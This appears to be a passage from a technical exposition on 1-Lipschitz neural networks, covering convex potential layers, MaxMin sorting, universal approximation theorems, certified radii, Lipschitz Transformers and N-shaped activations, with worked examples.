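ReLU layers can implement the three factors on a bounded set if their biases keep the relevant neurons active. P may require a step smaller than 2/‖W‖², but a CPL always uses a step of exactly 2/‖W‖². Adding a neuron with a long weight vector shortens the step by increasing ‖W‖, and a sufficiently negative bias keeps this neuron inactive so that it adds nothing to the output.

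All of this concerns dense layers. In a convolutional CPL, W has to be a convolution, and the factors of a given convolution need not be convolutions themselves.

### Swapping and sorting

The fold in a ReLU layer is useful when inputs lie on both sides of it. One example is MaxMin, the Householder activation with W = (−1, 1)ᵀ/√2, which folds the plane along the line x₁ = x₂. Here ‖W‖ = 1 and h = 2. For the input (3, 5), the pre-activation is 2/√2 = √2, and the layer subtracts 2 · √2 · (−1, 1)/√2 = (−2, 2), which gives (5, 3). The input (5, 3) has a negative pre-activation, so the layer leaves it unchanged.

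Sorting three numbers takes more than one layer. When x₂ < x₁ < x₃, sorting in descending order sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₃, x₁, x₂), and the matrix of this permutation is not symmetric. Murari and colleagues sort with three layers, which compare the first and second entries, then the first and third, then the second and third. For example, the first layer leaves (4, 2, 7) unchanged, the second turns it into (7, 2, 4), and the third turns that into (7, 4, 2).

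One CPL can also apply MaxMin to many separate pairs at once, using one column of W for each pair. Two CPLs can reproduce an orthogonal matrix on a bounded set, so on that set 3n dense CPLs can compute anything that n dense orthogonal layers, each followed by MaxMin, can compute. If a dense CPL network does worse than such an orthogonal network with a third of its depth, the cause must be training, because suitable weights exist.

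### Approximating any scalar function

Murari and colleagues went beyond linear maps to arbitrary 1-Lipschitz functions, proving the first universal approximation theorems for networks of this kind. Their networks first apply an affine lifting Q(x) = Q̂x + q̂ into h dimensions (here h is the network's width). They then apply ReLU layers with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and steps between 0 and 2, and take the inner product with a unit vector v to produce a scalar. The theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not bound the norm of Q̂.

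The first theorem states that these networks are dense in the scalar 1-Lipschitz functions. For every such function f on a closed and bounded set and every ε > 0, some network differs from f by less than ε everywhere on the set. Width and depth may be as large as necessary.

One of their two proofs uses a theorem by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It says that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions is dense if it has two properties:

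- Whenever two functions belong to the family, their maximum and their minimum do too.
- For any two points and any two values that are no farther apart than the points, some function in the family takes these values there.

To see why this is enough, fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a function from the family that agrees with f at x and at y. Near y, this function stays below f + ε. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set, so the minimum of finitely many of these functions is below f + ε everywhere and still equals f at x. If we do this for finitely many points x, the maximum of the results is also above f − ε everywhere.

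The networks have both properties. For any two points, an affine function with a slope of at most 1 along the line between them can take any permitted pair of values, and it needs no residual layers. A larger network can compute the maximum of two networks by running them side by side in separate coordinates. Another layer puts their outputs f(x) and g(x) into the state as f(x)v₁ and g(x)v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the two readout vectors. A final neuron with weights −v₁/√2 and v₂/√2 then applies MaxMin to the outputs, and reading along v₁ gives the maximum.

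The second proof is more explicit. Every continuous piecewise affine function is a maximum of minimums of affine functions, and if it is 1-Lipschitz, each affine piece has a gradient of length at most 1. The lifting computes all the pieces at once, and MaxMin layers take the minimums and then their maximum. These networks therefore represent every piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz function exactly, and such functions can approximate every other 1-Lipschitz function.

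For example, let N be the function of one variable that has slope 1 up to x = 0, slope −1 from 0 to 1, and slope 1 again after that, with N(0) = 0. It can be written as

N(x) = max(min(x, −x), x − 2).

The lifting sends x to (x, −x, x − 2). One layer moves the smaller of the first two entries to the front, and a second layer moves the larger of the first and third entries to the front. At x = 3, the state goes from (3, −3, 1) to (−3, 3, 1) and then to (1, 3, −3), whose first entry is N(3) = 1.

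### The norm of the lifting

The lifting in this example stretches distances by √3 because it copies x into three coordinates. The function N is still 1-Lipschitz, but a certificate that multiplies the layers' constants must use √3, which makes the radius only 58% as large. With h affine pieces, the factor can reach √h. Dividing the lifting by its norm restores the bound of 1 but reduces the output's slopes by the same factor.

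Practical networks use liftings of norm 1. In the original CPL networks, the lifting appends zeros. Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not show that such networks are dense. Based on their analysis, they recommend leaving the lifting unconstrained and adding a penalty to the training loss at sampled points where the network's gradient norm exceeds 1. This may work for applications that need only an approximately 1-Lipschitz function, but it is unsuitable for certification because the gradient norm can exceed 1 between the samples.

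Their second theorem avoids the problem with a different architecture of width d + 3. The state consists of three numbers and a vector of length d. Every residual layer applies MaxMin to the first two numbers, leaves the third unchanged and applies a CPL-type layer to the vector. Affine maps between these layers can mix the four parts. In each map, the norms of the matrix blocks that feed into any one part of the output add up to at most 1. The lifting has a similar limit for each part, and the absolute values of the readout weights add up to at most 1.

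These rules ensure that each part of the state, taken alone, is a 1-Lipschitz function of the network's input. MaxMin preserves this property because the maximum and minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz, and the readout preserves it because it takes at most a weighted average. The affine maps need not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, a map could keep the first number and also copy it into the second, which stretches distances by up to √2.

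In the proof, the vector holds a copy of the input x, and the affine pieces are computed one at a time. The first entry holds the minimum found so far, the second holds the next piece, and the third holds the largest of the minimums already completed. For N, the width is 4. The lifting produces (x, −x, 0, x), which MaxMin turns into (|x|, −|x|, 0, x). An affine map then replaces the first two entries with −|x| and x − 2, and another MaxMin puts N(x) in the first entry.

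| | Limit on the lifting | Between the layers | Width | Guaranteed 1-Lipschitz | Proved dense by these theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem | none | nothing | unlimited | only after a check of the whole function | yes |
| Second theorem | norm 1 for each part | constrained affine maps | d + 3 | yes | yes |
| CPL networks in practice | norm 1 | padding, pooling, truncation | free | yes | no |

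The second theorem depends little on the CPL. In the proof, the residual layer acting on the vector is always the identity, so the only nonlinear operation is MaxMin on a single pair of numbers. Murari and colleagues include the more general layer because it may approximate functions more efficiently in practice. They also note that the architecture might not be universal without the affine maps.

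Neither theorem gives a useful bound on the size of the network. Their explicit approximation of a general function divides the input region into small simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and the number of simplices grows exponentially with the dimension. For images with 3072 values, the network would be far too large to build. The theorems show that nothing is excluded in principle, but they don't show that a network of ordinary size can approximate a good classifier.

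A small experiment by Celledoni and colleagues suggests that contracting steps may be an inefficient way to build some functions. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks with ten residual layers to classify points in the plane, repeating the training 100 times for each design. Median accuracy was similar, at 97.33% for networks that used only contracting gradient flows and 98% for networks that alternated them with other vector fields. They treat total integration time as a measure of complexity, and its median was 19.82 for the first design and 1.84 for the second. Their approximation theorem also combines contracting flows with flows that expand distances and flows that move points along spheres around the origin. The sphere-preserving flows provide rotations directly, whereas a CPL network has to build them from reflections.

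### Several outputs

A classifier needs one score per class. Murari and colleagues extend their first theorem to functions with c outputs by running c scalar networks side by side. The combined network can approximate such a function as closely as desired, but it need not be 1-Lipschitz. Even if each score is 1-Lipschitz, the score vector can change up to √c times as much as the input, or about 3.16 times for ten classes.

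Certified radii shrink by less than this factor. The difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores changes at most twice as fast as the input, so half the margin is always a valid radius. This is 71% of the usual radius.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) explain in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that the scalar proof does not extend to vectors because it is built entirely on maximums and minimums, and vectors have no natural order to define these.

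Their main result carries the first theorem over to Transformers, the networks behind current language models. A Transformer processes a query together with a context, a collection of vectors called tokens. Its attention layers update the query with a weighted average of the tokens. Furuya and colleagues turn this update into a gradient step on a convex potential, the logarithm of the average of exp⟨x, Ay⟩ over the tokens y, where A is a trainable matrix:

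x ↦ x − η Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ, with weights pⱼ proportional to exp⟨x, Ayⱼ⟩.

For a fixed context, the step is 1-Lipschitz in x if η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible value of ‖Ay‖². Networks that alternate such steps with CPL-type layers can approximate any scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a given Lipschitz constant in the context. The lifting is again unconstrained, as is the norm of the readout. The permitted η also depends on which vectors can reach each layer, which Furuya and colleagues consider hard to estimate or certify in practice.

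### The N-shaped function and the choice of activation

The function N also shows how much can depend on width and activation. If a network passes only one number from layer to layer (d = 1), no stack of CPLs with ReLU neurons equals N on the interval from −2 to 3, however many neurons k each layer has.

Because N has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, every layer must preserve lengths on its input interval. With d = 1, a ReLU layer has slope 1 only where all its neurons are inactive, and slope −1 only where all are active. Each neuron switches on or off only once as the input increases, so the layer can leave the interval unchanged, mirror it, or fold it at a single point.

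The first layer that folds does so at some point p of the original interval. It sends p − t and p + t to the same number, and no later layer can separate them. If the stack equaled N, then N would be symmetric around p as far as the interval reaches on both sides, so p would have to be 0 or 1, where the slope of N changes. But N is not symmetric around 0, since N(−2) = −2 and N(2) = 0, or around 1, since N(−1) = −1 and N(3) = 1. Allowing small errors in this argument shows that such stacks cannot come arbitrarily close to N either.

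A strip of paper behaves the same way. Folding it at 0 lays the part from −2 to 0 on top of the part from 0 to 2, so a second fold at 1 also creases the paper at −1. On the shorter interval from −1 to 2, the left part ends exactly at the second fold, and two network layers are enough. The first computes u = −|x| and the second computes −1 + |u + 1|.

Adding one coordinate avoids the obstacle. In the plane, a single-neuron layer can fold the strip by less than 180 degrees, so that the outer arms stay clear of each other's creases. Starting from the straight strip, three folds bring both arms to 45 degrees from the middle section, and every two further folds halve both angles, which reach 5.6 degrees after nine folds. The coordinate along the middle section, with the appropriate sign, then approximates N on the whole interval from −2 to 3 with an error below 0.01. The lifting appends one zero,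 so it has norm 1. N is therefore not a counterexample to the universality of norm-1 liftings, although this does not prove that they are universal.

With another activation, a single layer with one neuron computes N exactly. Let σ(x) = min(max(x, 0), 1), a ReLU that stops rising at 1. It is non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, so the CPL permits it, and

x − 2σ(x)

equals x for negative x, −x between 0 and 1, and x − 2 above 1. Using this activation loses nothing compared with ReLU on a bounded set. Multiplying W and b by a small positive number c raises the ceiling from 1 to 1/c in the original units, and below the ceiling the two layers agree.

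In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert argue that MaxMin and activations with only two linear pieces restrict what networks of linear 1-Lipschitz layers can represent, even in one dimension. They propose an N-shaped activation with three linear pieces. A CPL with the capped ReLU and orthonormal columns wᵢ in W applies this kind of activation to each coordinate wᵢᵀx and leaves the component of x perpendicular to the columns unchanged.

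It is uncertain whether this would improve a trained CPL classifier. The closest evidence is that tanh had poor accuracy in the comparison by Meunier and colleagues. With tanh and a single weight w, the layer is x − (2/w) tanh(wx). Its slope is −1 at zero and approaches 1 far from zero on both sides, so the layer is a smooth version of N. The smooth bends shorten distances, which may outweigh the benefit of the extra bend. The capped ReLU has no smooth bends, so it could still improve the classifier despite the tanh result.
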